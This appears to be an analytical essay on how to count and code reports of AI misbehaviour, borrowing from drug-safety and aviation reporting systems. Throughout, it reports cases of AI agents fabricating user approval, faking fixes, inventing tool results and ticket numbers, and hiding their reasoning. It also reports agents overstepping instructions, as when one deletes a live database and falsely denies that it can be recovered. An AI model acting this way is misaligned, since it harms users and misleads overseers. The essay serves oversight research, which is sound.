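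Their search required a mention of AI, a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and an image or a link to a shared chat. It returned 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything borderline, reduced these to 183,420. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored each from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored 5 or more counted as credible reports. After removing duplicates, CLTR had 698 incidents.

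CLTR calls these incidents "scheming-related," a wider category than scheming. A single action against the user's wishes can qualify even if the model did nothing to hide it.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant | Not counted |
| 1 | An ordinary error, or a user who provoked the behavior | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without evidence | Not counted |
| 3 | Some evidence, but an ordinary explanation is at least as likely | Not counted |
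| 4 | Unusual behavior, with gaps in the evidence or context | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or somewhat doubtful | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited misconduct | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of misconduct in several steps, or of notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert conduct | 0 |

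Only the matplotlib case scored 8. Nearly three quarters of the 698 incidents have the lowest qualifying score, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182.

The scale also combines the quality of the evidence with the severity of the conduct, which drug reports keep separate. A perfect log of a minor act gets a 6, while a blurred screenshot of a serious one may get a 4 and be dropped. CLTR meant the scores for deciding what to investigate first, and a single number is convenient for that, but a shared database would do better with separate fields for evidence and severity.

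### Agreement on 52 posts

To test the scoring, two experts independently rated 52 posts, with a weighted kappa of 0.70. Weighted kappa suits an ordered scale because it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a 1 against a 7 counts 36 times as much as a 4 against a 5, although on CLTR's scale the smaller disagreement also determines whether the post becomes an incident.

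Nine language models then scored the same posts three times each. Opus 4.6 came closest to the experts' consensus, with an average kappa of 0.77, and was also the most consistent with itself. This doesn't show that the model outperformed the experts, because the consensus was mostly an average of two ratings, which is steadier than either expert's ratings alone. CLTR also picked the best of the nine models on the same 52 posts it used to measure them.

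A bigger problem is that the 52 posts included examples of every behavior CLTR was looking for, whereas in the real collection only about one post in 200 was credible. If the model wrongly gave a 5 or more to one post in 500, it would produce about 367 false reports over 183,420 posts, or two fifths of the 895. A test on 52 selected posts can't rule out an error rate that low. Reading a random sample of the 895 and trying to trace each one to its source would be more informative.

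### Fakes and duplicates

Anyone can edit a screenshot. Shared chat links are much harder to fake because the AI company hosts the conversation, although a link may not show every setting that influenced it. But many agents run in a command line or a coding program, where there is no chat to share, so a rule that accepted only links would miss much of what agents do.

CLTR instructed its model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. This should catch clumsy fakes but can't do much about careful ones, since the model has only what the forger chose to show. One screenshot appears to show Claude using hidden text to try to deceive a second model, which summarizes Claude's reasoning for users, and the second model refusing to go along. CLTR includes the screenshot but notes that it couldn't verify it. Contacting the person who posted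 an incident would help, and the study suggests doing so for uses that need more certainty.

CLTR removed duplicates in three stages. Software first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. Finally, people checked 14 incidents that had gone viral. This approach is sensible when posts have no session numbers, but it can count two strangers' cases as one incident if their Claude agents deleted data in the same month. CLTR accepts that its total may be somewhat too high or too low.

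### How far the Yellow Card comparison goes

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with Yellow Card, where patients also report their own reactions and nobody can verify every report. They argue that the reports are still valuable, and the British comparisons support this.

Yellow Card reports, though, go to a regulator that can ask the reporter questions, while CLTR collects posts that people wrote for their followers. CLTR removes usernames before anyone reviews the posts, which protects privacy but makes follow-up harder. Many of the 698 reports would lack the identifiable reporter that ICH's rules require.

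The people who report also differ. Software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In this the collection resembles Yellow Card before 2005, when professionals did the reporting. An office worker whose assistant invents a sales figure is much less likely than a developer to recognize the problem, take a screenshot and post it on X. But developers may be unable to post what happens in confidential code.

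Many other users report to the company instead. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, counts user complaints and bug reports among the "incident analogues" that companies collect. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains that these stay private because a detailed record of harm could help someone sue. Some of the companies' own material is far more extensive than the public collection. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behavior. Episodes and incidents are different units, so the two totals can't give a reporting rate.

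### From March to August

CLTR counted 65 incidents in the first month of its study and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about scheming doesn't explain the whole increase. The models may have become more prone to misbehave, but people were also giving agents more work, and several new agent products came out during those months. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. CLTR lists all of these explanations without choosing between them. Yellow Card analysts have a similar difficulty, and the pharmacogenetics study used percentages because growing awareness had probably pushed up the number of reports.

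The study has since become a standing project, the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news item about the observatory's report of August 28. The total had reached 1,664 by August 9.

July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was about the same as in the last month of the original study. The near-doubling that made headlines came after an unusually quiet June. The 30 days to August 7 set a record of 11.3 a day, up from the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. That is a modest rise over five months, much smaller than the fivefold rise before it.

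Most incidents caused no significant harm, though the observatory rated a growing share as more severe. In one case Eastern Eye describes, an OpenClaw agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so its user could have the place. The agent later apologized but couldn't restore the other member's position.

### A message the user never wrote

One of CLTR's cases shows why an AI report needs fields for the reporter and for confirmation. While working on a user's website, Claude generated the message "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and treated it as the user's permission. It then deployed the site, deleting files in the process. When the user objected, Claude said the user had written the message.

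The observatory's August report describes more such cases, including one in which an agent made up an order, in its user's writing style, to delete a directory of source code.

Suppose a shop owner with no technical training reports such a case as "It put words in my mouth and wiped my site." The report should keep that wording. A coder might enter "User approval fabricated" and "Files deleted without permission," but those terms don't show that the whole site was gone.

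The reporter field should record whether the reporter is an ordinary user, a professional developer, an employee of the AI company or an automated monitor. It should also record what the reporter could see, which the drug form does not. A doctor usually has both the training and the test results, but an experienced programmer who saw only a model's final answer may know less about what the model did than a shop owner who saved the whole transcript.

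Even the whole transcript might not settle this case, because the forged permission could appear there as the user's own message. The company's logs should show whether the user typed it or the model generated it. Reviewers should confirm each act separately, using logs where they exist, because a log might confirm the deletion but not who wrote the message. The report should name who checked the logs. It also needs separate values for "not checked" and "log no longer exists", or they will look like evidence against the user.

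Claude's own account shouldn't count as confirming or refuting a report. Many of CLTR's incidents include an admission by the model. In one, a coding agent that had faked a bug fix said it did so "so you'd stop being angry." But a model accused of misbehavior may produce an explanation that fits the conversation. The user can check that the result was false, but the only evidence for the motive is the model's own statement.

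Reports that nobody can confirm should stay in the database, labeled as unconfirmed. CLTR reasonably left out posts without evidence because it wanted to establish that these behaviors occur outside the laboratory. But if thirty bookkeepers complained within a week that the same assistant had changed accounts they had closed, and none of them had a screenshot, CLTR's search wouldn't collect their posts. A drug regulator that received thirty similar complaints about one tablet would keep them all on record and have reason to call the manufacturer.

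### What the user never sees

A patient with a rash can hardly miss it. A user may never learn that an agent skipped half the checks it reported.

CLTR's collection contains some near misses. For months, Grok told a user about nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers for edits to the online encyclopedia Grokipedia. Gemini mentioned a user's past work with a programming tool called Alembic, then falsely called this a logical guess when the user asked how it knew. The user found out, and could post about it, only because the app displayed reasoning that contained the plan to hide the source.

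Some drug reactions are also invisible to patients, who don't feel the early stages of many liver injuries. Doctors find these injuries with blood tests. Checks on AI models have a problem that blood tests don't, because a model can alter a log or behave differently when it recognizes a check.

User reports and monitor reports should therefore go into the same database, with each report labeled by source. If models became better at concealment, users would send fewer reports even if misconduct was rising. Monitors might still catch some of the misconduct, and an analyst who saw user reports fall while monitor detections rose would have reason to worry. The two changes could cancel out in a combined total.

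## Comparing report counts when the number of uses is unknown

A fall in user reports could mean that a model misbehaves less, that fewer people use it, or that users have stopped reporting. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = uses × chance of the event per use × share of events reported

With voluntary reports, an analyst usually knows only the number of reports. Suppose a regulator has 20 reports of nightmares with a new drug. If 10,000 patients took it and doctors reported a tenth of the cases, 200 patients (2%) had nightmares. If a million patients took it and doctors reported one case in a hundred, 2,000 patients (0.2%) had them. CLTR's count of AI incidents, which comes from posts, has the same gap because nobody knows how many agent sessions there were in total.

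### Two ratios that need no count of users

Drug safety gets around part of the problem by comparing reports with other reports. The method is called disproportionality analysis, and it starts from a table of four counts:

| | Event of interest | All other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| All other drugs | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of everyone else's. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

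PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc

Suppose the database has 500 reports about the new drug, including the 20 of nightmares, and 100,000 reports about other drugs, including 1,000 of nightmares. The PRR is 4% / 1% = 4. The ROR is (20 × 99,000) / (480 × 1,000), or about 4.1.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) developed the PRR using the UK's Yellow Card database. It required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes a chance result unlikely. The nightmares meet all three criteria, with a chi-squared of about 45. Another common rule uses the ROR's 95% confidence interval. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of a cancer treatment, requires at least three reports and an interval entirely above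 1. The standard error of the ROR's logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), so the interval for the nightmares is 2.6 to 6.5.

The ratio of a to b doesn't depend on the number of patients. If twice as many people take the drug, a and b both double. The ratio also stays the same if doctors become twice as likely to report every reaction to the drug.

But neither ratio measures risk. Suppose the new drug and the older drugs each cause nightmares in one patient per 1,000. The new drug also causes 24 other reactions per 1,000 patients, and the older drugs cause 99. If doctors report every case, nightmares make up 1 in 25 reports for the new drug and 1 in 100 for the older ones. The PRR is 4, although the new drug is no more likely to cause nightmares and causes fewer reactions overall. Similarly, an AI model that rarely misbehaves could have a high PRR for its one remaining kind of misbehavior.

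### How well the ratios find real reactions

Evans and colleagues tested their criteria on the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports in the UK. The method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998, of which 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions is good evidence that the method picks up real effects, but it doesn't show how many reactions the method missed. The method would probably work less well on drugs with few reports.

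*Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) compared 15 algorithms, based on five statistical methods, on 220 products in seven databases, using a reference set of adverse reactions. No algorithm was best everywhere. The choice of statistic had little effect on the achievable performance, but the threshold for calling something a signal had a large effect. Precision fell over a product's lifetime with every method, perhaps because analysts find the clearest reactions early.

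Candore and colleagues advise organizations to test a method's performance on the database where they will use it. The operators of an AI database could adopt the PRR for its simplicity, but they would need to test the threshold of 2 on AI reports.

### Publicity, newness and masking

Reporting habits can change the PRR even when patients' reactions stay the same. The table starts from the nightmare example and changes one thing at a time.

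| Change | New drug | Other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 500 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 4.0 |
| A news story doubles reports of nightmares with the new drug | 40 of 520 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 7.7 |
| Doctors report every reaction twice as often because the drug is new | 40 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 4.0 |
| 1,500 more patients report a sore arm from the new drug | 20 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1.0 |
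| Another drug attracts 3,000 more reports of nightmares | 20 of 500 | 4,000 of 103,000 | 1.0 |

Publicity is the hardest of these to correct for, because the extra reports may describe real nightmares that doctors would otherwise have ignored. In the table, newness is harmless only because it raises all reports equally. In practice, doctors may watch a new drug for particular reactions and ignore others.

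The last two rows show masking, in which a heavily reported event or product hides a signal. The analyst can remove the sore-arm reports, or those for the other drug, and recalculate. In an AI database, reports of false claims of finished work could easily cause the same problem by shrinking the share of every rarer behavior reported for the same model.

Evans and colleagues traced 13% of signals to underlying disease. In AI reports, the task also plays this role. A coding agent will have more reports of altered tests than a chat assistant whose users never give it tests to run, so it should be compared with other coding agents.

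### One set of AI reports and three answers

In this invented example, a shared database has 600 reports about a coding agent built on Model M and 10,000 about agents built on other models. The people who classify the reports can choose the term "Test altered to pass" or "Test switched off," and no report has both.

| What the analyst counts | Model M | Other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Test altered to pass" | 30 of 600 | 200 of 10,000 | 2.5 |
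| The same term, after Model M's coders file 12 of the 30 under "Test switched off" | 18 of 600 | 200 of 10,000 | 1.5 |
| Both terms merged | 36 of 600 | 600 of 10,000 | 1.0 |

The first row passes all three of Evans and colleagues' criteria, with an ROR of about 2.6. Model M behaves the same way in the second row, but the signal disappears because Model M's coders treat an ambiguous act, such as commenting out part of a test, differently from the other models' coders.

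Merging the terms keeps that disagreement from affecting the result, since the 12 reports count either way. But it also hides that Model M may edit tests where other models switch them off. The merged count suits an analyst interested in any kind of tampering, while an engineer trying to fix Model M needs the separate counts.

Shared codes matter more for the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) than for a simple count because the PRR compares a developer's reports with those from other organizations. A developer that codes its own reports consistently can follow its totals over time, but it can't calculate a meaningful PRR if its competitors use the same term for something else.

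### Pilots' reports and airline departures

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a large database that lacks the same quantities. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff can use it to report safety problems in confidence. NASA states that the reports cannot show the total frequency of events or a stable trend. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which describes a catalog of AI agent failures, cites this limit and applies it to that catalog.

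According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which funds the ASRS, some staff don't know the system exists, and the motivation to report varies considerably between parts of the industry. The FAA also offers limited immunity from penalties to people who report within ten days, so a pilot who has broken a rule has an extra reason to file. The FAA advises against using the reports to infer distributions or trends in general, but considers them potentially very effective for identifying hazards.

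Report counts can still set a minimum for the number of events. The reference site doc.surf quotes NASA's example of 34,404 reported altitude overshoots, in which an aircraft goes past its intended altitude, from January 1988 through December 1994. That is about 4,900 a year, and the true number should be at least as high. This assumes that the reports are accurate, and NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it doesn't verify them.

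NASA also surveyed pilots directly through the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. A survey can collect each pilot's flight hours as well as what went wrong, so in principle it supplies the missing denominator. But *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that an outside review concluded nobody should use the data to measure rates or trends. Figures from the National Academies show part of the problem. Pilots counted 928 landings made while another aircraft was on or crossing the runway, and 20 pilots accounted for 497 of them. Many answers were round numbers such as 10, 20 or 100, which suggests guessing. Users asked how often an AI agent had ignored their instructions in the past two months would probably guess too.

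Airline accident rates avoid the problem by counting departures. Airlines record every departure whether or not anything goes wrong, so the denominator doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. The numerator is nearly complete because an airline accident is hard to hide. An airline with two accidents in four million departures has a rate of 0.5 per million, while one with a single accident in 500,000 departures has a rate of 2 per million. Departures are a better denominator than flight hours because takeoff and landing carry much of the risk, and each happens once per flight regardless of its length.

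This works much less well for minor events that only the crew notices. Analysts would still know the number of departures, but not what share of the events had reached the database.

### Rates from developers' own logs

AI developers can often estimate the rate of misbehavior directly because they hold logs of ordinary use. They can draw a random sample, search it for misbehavior, and divide the number of cases found by the number of turns, sessions or tasks examined. This estimate does not depend on voluntary reports.

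OpenAI published such rates, per 100,000 responses, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the last response in each conversation against a written description of each behavior. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 conversations from March 2026, and the GPT-5.2 sample about 200,000 from December 2025 and January 2026.

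| Behavior | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished a task it hadn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 17.6 |

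The grader judged that about one in 386 GPT-5.4 responses falsely claimed that work was complete. That rate hardly changed between the models, but the rate of false statements about tools roughly tripled. User complaints could not have shown this as clearly.

The rates cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, outside developers' software, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the rates exclude much of the work in which an agent could do serious damage.

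The main aim of OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was to predict these rates before a model's release. The researchers took earlier conversations, removed the old model's reply and had the new model write another. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 for the calculator trick, about a twentieth of the actual rate. Such forecasts are promising but can't yet replace measuring the rates after release.

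Random samples also often miss very rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10 million responses, a sample of 700,000 has a 93% chance of containing no examples. A service that produces a billion responses a day would still have about 100 cases daily. Reports from users and targeted monitors are more likely to reveal them.

### Different detectors and different tasks

Two published rates may differ because the developers searched for different things. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own employees' coding-agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate testing, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million, there were 1 to 5 moderate alerts per 100,000 sessions. False claims of completion alone were far more frequent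 in ChatGPT, at 259 per 100,000 responses. This doesn't show that the coding agents were more honest, because the monitor raised alerts for more serious conduct and one rate is per session while the other is per response.

A company's own counts also stop being comparable when it changes its detector. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5's scores on an older safety test had to be recalculated after the graders changed. A shared reference set, like the one needed for the concealment query, would let developers compare their detectors.

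Comparing two sources can also give a rough estimate of how many cases both miss. Suppose users report 50 real cases and a monitor finds 400, including 40 of those the users reported. The monitor found 80% of the user-reported cases. If it found the same share of all cases, there would be 500 in total, of which users reported a tenth. The estimate is too low if some cases, such as successful concealment, are hard for both to spot.

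Even when developers use identical detectors, comparing their overall rates can be misleading if their models do different mixes of tasks. Two models might each misbehave in 10 of every 100,000 chats and 500 of every 100,000 coding tasks. If one developer's traffic is 90% chat and 10% coding, and the other's is half chat and half coding, their overall rates will be 59 and 255 per 100,000. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of task would remove the difference. Developers could also recalculate their overall rates for one agreed mix of tasks, as statisticians do when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations.

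OpenAI's figures for two models show how much the choice of tasks matters. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for higher-severity misbehavior roughly half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's safety overview of Astra. OpenAI also tested whether the models would exceed their authorized scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none, as OpenAI reported when it announced Astra. Astra did better both times, but the two results would give a buyer quite different expectations of it.

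A smaller problem is that rates change over time. In Williams and colleagues' data, the rate of a typical behavior varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. A developer that published only its best week could look better than a competitor with the same average rate.

When usage data is private, researchers can compare models by giving each one the same public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat dataset to 15 models from four companies and had one OpenAI model judge all the answers. This holds both the task mix and the detector constant. Replacing the judge with another OpenAI model reversed only 5 of the 105 pairwise rankings, though two judges from one company could share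 a bias toward its products.

WildChat conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and most are short. When Sheahan and Carroll compared predictions based on WildChat with ChatGPT traffic for OpenAI's models, errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most connected with agents than for the rest. The approach is good enough for comparing ordinary chat, but comparing agents requires a newer public collection of agent tasks.

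### One fault in thousands of copies

The calculator trick is a learned behavior that every copy of the model shares. At a rate of 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses, a service that produced 100 million responses in a day would have 35,200 cases, all of which may come from a single fault in training. Counting them as one fault would hide how many users were affected, but 35,200 incident reports would suggest 35,200 separate problems.

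Drug-safety systems count each patient who has a reaction, even if the drug causes all the reactions in the same way. Similarly, the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 count as two accidents in aviation, although the same flight-control system contributed to both. The Agent Incident Registry instead gives each campaign one record, however many victims or files it involves. This suits a catalog of distinct problems, but the number of records can't serve as the numerator of a rate.

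The session is a better unit for rates than the single response, for the same reasons that it works as the "patient" in an individual report. Counting single responses can make a problem look smaller than users find it. If each response had an independent 0.259% chance of a false completion claim, a conversation with 50 responses would have a 12% chance of containing at least one. Real errors probably cluster, so the developer should count affected sessions directly. If an agent tries a forbidden command 40 times in one session, that session counts once, and the number of attempts goes in a separate field.

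Near-identical reports also undermine the statistics for voluntary reports, because the chi-squared test treats reports as independent. A faulty update can produce hundreds of them in an afternoon. Suppose 25 of Model M's 30 reports of altered tests came from one such update. Counting those 25 as one report leaves 6 cases among 576 reports and lowers the PRR from 2.5 to 0.5, provided that the other models' reports contain no similar clusters.

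Each report therefore needs a fault number as well as a session number. Once an investigator has traced the cause, reports with the same cause get the same fault number. Ten thousand affected sessions may need only one repair if they share a fault number. The developer would have far more to fix if those sessions had fifty fault numbers, even though the session rate would be the same.

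## How the ADREP taxonomy codes events apart from causes

ICAO's ADREP taxonomy, a set of definitions for gathering and reporting accident and incident data, has one list of codes for what happened and separate lists for what describes or explains it. Aviation authorities use it to file and search reports while an investigation is under way. They can't wait for a fault number, because nobody can assign one until the fault is found, which may take months.

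ICAO led the development of ADREP. According to aviationreporting.eu's *The role of Taxonomies*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since taken over its detailed upkeep because ECCAIRS, the European system for storing and exchanging reports, is based on it.

### Attributes, values and chains of events

ICAO's *ECCAIRS 2 Workshop* (2026), training material for an August course in Bangkok, describes the taxonomy as a set of entities, attributes and values. Entities include aircraft and aerodromes. An aircraft's attributes include its propulsion type, and "turboprop" is one of the values a coder can choose. Attributes and values have written definitions. A few attributes, such as the narrative, take free text.

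Events have their own list, with up to four levels of detail. The codes below come from ECCAIRS's *Events* (2010), the list for an earlier version of the software.

| Level | Code | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000000 | Aircraft, system or component |
| 2 | 1320000 | Landing gear |
| 3 | 1321000 | Main landing gear |
| 4 | 1321001 | Main gear partial collapse or retraction |

MedDRA coders choose only from the lowest level, but an ADREP coder can stop at any of the four levels. If a pilot reports only that "the landing gear failed," the coder enters the level 2 code. *ECCAIRS Coding Guide* (Krastins, 2010), an EASA checklist, tells coders to be as specific as they can without speculating. A search for landing gear events finds both the vague and the detailed reports.

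Most occurrences need several event codes. Coders enter them in time order, give each a phase of flight, and link each to the aircraft, aerodrome or air traffic unit concerned. NoA DQT WG's *ECCAIRS Coding Guidance* (2022), from a working group of European safety analysts, gives an example that starts with confusion over a call sign, the name an aircraft uses on the radio. One aircraft makes a taxiing error as a result and enters a runway, and another has to break off its landing:

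Call sign confusion → Taxi clearance deviation → Runway incursion → Go-around

ICAO calls some events, such as impact damage, "consequential," meaning that something must have led to them. A consequential event can't be the first in the chain, so a coder who doesn't know what came before it enters "Unknown" as the preceding event.

The order of events can change the meaning of a record. Krastins gives the example of an aircraft found beside a runway with broken landing gear. The gear may have broken before the aircraft left the runway, or the rough ground may have broken it afterwards. The Polish aviation authority, ULC, uses a similar sequence in its guidance: main gear partial collapse, runway overrun, impact damage. If a coder swapped the first two codes, the record would describe a different accident. A list of events can therefore suggest a cause, so coders need evidence for the order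 as well as for each event.

### Factors that describe and factors that explain

Coders can attach descriptive and explanatory factors to an event. Descriptive factors add detail about the event, such as the aircraft system involved. Explanatory factors give reasons for it, often human or organizational ones. *A Human Factors Approach for the Analysis and the Encoding of Aviation* (Pouliquen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2005) matches events to the question "what?", descriptive factors to "how?" and explanatory factors to "why?"

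Each factor has a subject and a modifier, which states how the subject was involved. An explanatory factor also includes the kind of person or organization it applies to. ICAO takes the subjects from the SHELL model, which describes how a person interacts with procedures and other "software," with hardware, with the environment and with other people. Code 401010000, for example, covers problems between people and standard operating procedures, such as an ambiguously written procedure.

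A real accident shows how the parts fit together. On June 22, 2003, a Diamond DA-40, a light aircraft, lost power during its initial climb at Bernières-d'Ailly in France, and the pilot made a forced landing. The French accident investigator, the BEA, established that the fuel system's design was inadequate. A service bulletin and an airworthiness directive followed. A simplified coding could look like this:

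| Part of the record | Entry | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | Loss of engine power | Initial climb |
| Event 2 | Forced landing (3080000) | Landing |
| Descriptive factor for event 1 | Fuel system | |
| Explanatory factor for event 1 | Inadequate design, by the manufacturer | |

The pilot's account would have been enough to fill in both events on the day of the accident, but the BEA could fill in the factors only after investigating. If it had first suspected the pilot's handling of the fuel and later blamed the design, it would have changed the explanatory factor, and the accident would have stayed in every count of power losses and forced landings.

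The separation also lets analysts begin a study with either a type of event or an explanatory factor. The BEA has published safety studies of fuel starvation and mid-air collisions, which are types of event. It has also studied "get-home-itis," the pressure a pilot feels to complete a journey, which is an explanatory factor.

Event codes are more stable than explanations, but Krastins tells coders to revise the events when new information arrives. For instance, a warning light may turn out to have been false, meaning the engine failure it indicated never happened.

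### Several reports under one file number

A pilot, a controller and an airport may all report the same runway incursion. Under the European guidance, the authority puts their reports under one file number, so the incursion counts once. The reporters' own descriptions stay in separate fields, and organizations may remove only personal details from them. The authority then writes a narrative that combines all the reports.

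Keeping every report of an event in one record is a better model for AI reports than cancelling surplus reports, as drug-safety databases can do with duplicates. If an agent deletes a company's data, the user may report that the files are gone, the hosting company may have a log of the command, and the developer's monitor may have flagged the session. All three belong in one record, so that a later reader can see any conflict between them about what happened.

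Duplicates are already common in public accounts of AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues began their registry of agent failures with 602 candidate records and merged 115 into others, which left 487. They kept a list of the merge decisions so that users can check the total.

### Coders agree less about causes

Pouliquen and colleagues gave ten published reports of general aviation accidents and incidents, including the DA-40 one, to three teams, each with an investigator and a human-factors specialist. The teams' coding choices varied more for explanatory factors than for events or descriptive factors. Because the reports already contained the BEA's analysis, the teams differed over how to code causes that the BEA had already written down.

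The teams generally coded a human factor, such as fatigue, the same way when it was explicit in the report, but they interpreted hints of one differently. The comparison was strict, counting even neighboring codes on the same branch as a disagreement, and it covered only ten fairly simple cases. The three teams agreed on a coding for each case after discussion, but few reporting systems could assign three teams to every report.

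Coders have had similar trouble with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts the human causes of accidents, from operators' mistakes to failures of supervision and management. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested the system in military air traffic control and found low consensus on the categories among both controllers and human-factors specialists.

When 123 naval aviators applied the US Defense Department's version to two accident scenarios, they agreed reasonably well on most of the codes that didn't apply, but did not reach acceptable agreement on the codes that at least half of them thought did. Averaging over all the codes would hide this disagreement, because most codes in a long list don't apply to a given accident.

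Other studies found better agreement. Coders of air force accidents in Oman reached kappas above 0.40 on 14 HFACS categories, with raw agreement between 65% and 100%. In another test, 125 safety professionals who had just completed a two-day workshop sorted 95 causal factors reliably, but someone had already extracted those factors from the accident reports. Identifying the causes in a report is probably harder than sorting a list of them.

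### Too many codes

ADREP 2000, the version of the taxonomy that Pouliquen and colleagues tested, has 493 events, 1,550 descriptive factors and 552 explanatory factors. The 1987 version had 142 explanatory factors. They regard the long list as a useful record of fifty years of investigations, but they found that investigators struggled to pick the best term, knew some parts of the taxonomy better than others, and didn't always check the definitions. Some facts could be coded as either an event or a descriptive factor.

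Hieminga and Turkoglu (2019), in *Risks Associated with Aircraft Maintenance in European Commercial Air Transport*, found the same difficulty in everyday reports. They obtained 7,158 maintenance-related incidents, with 14,055 event codes, from Europe's central database. Only 36% of the codes came from the maintenance branch, and only 19% used that branch's fourth and most useful level. Many of the other codes properly described outcomes or technical faults, so the 36% is not an accuracy rate. But in most cases the codes didn't show what had gone wrong during maintenance. A drawback of letting coders stop at any level is that many will stop early.

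The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) chose a smaller scheme. Its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* describes three levels that broadly follow the structure of ADREP 2000, and states that a relatively simple scheme greatly improves data quality. The scheme includes only categories that people report often or that are rare but important.

The European and Australian systems code call sign confusion differently. In the European system, coders have to decide whether to enter it from the crew's perspective or from air traffic control's. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau has one category for both a pilot who answers another aircraft's call and a controller who instructs the wrong aircraft. Its coders can't disagree about the perspective, but an analyst who wants only the controllers' mistakes will have to read the reports.

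A simpler scheme doesn't guarantee that coders will agree, however. Hieminga and Turkoglu wrote a two-level scheme with 13 groups and 69 categories, and asked six experts to apply it to 25 sample reports. The experts chose the same group as the researchers in 51% of cases and the same category in 31%. Yet they generally thought the new categories described the incidents better than the original codes. Coders can therefore disagree about which category to use even when each thinks their choice fits well. Some of the 69 categories were broad enough to overlap with more specific ones, which probably reduced agreement.

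European aviation reporting now concentrates on a reduced set of just over 280 data fields, according to aviationreporting.eu's *RIT-E5X Data Files*. That is still far too many for someone reporting a misbehaving chatbot.

An AI vocabulary would do better to start from the Australian model, with a few dozen acts on two or three levels and clear rules for overlaps. The ATSB's rule for admitting categories would also work well for AI. Falsely claiming to have finished work would qualify because it is common, and disabling a monitor would qualify even if it were very rare.

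### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database. Kumar and colleagues record that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Jason Lemkin, the software investor using the agent, wrote on X that it then told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback worked.

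An ADREP-style record would start with these events. The phases are a proposed equivalent of the phases of flight.

| Order | Event | Phase | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User instructs agent to change nothing | Instruction | Transcript |
| 2 | Agent runs a command that deletes the live database | Action | Command log |
| 3 | Agent tells user that the data can't be restored | Report to user | Transcript |
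| 4 | User restores the data | Recovery | Database log |

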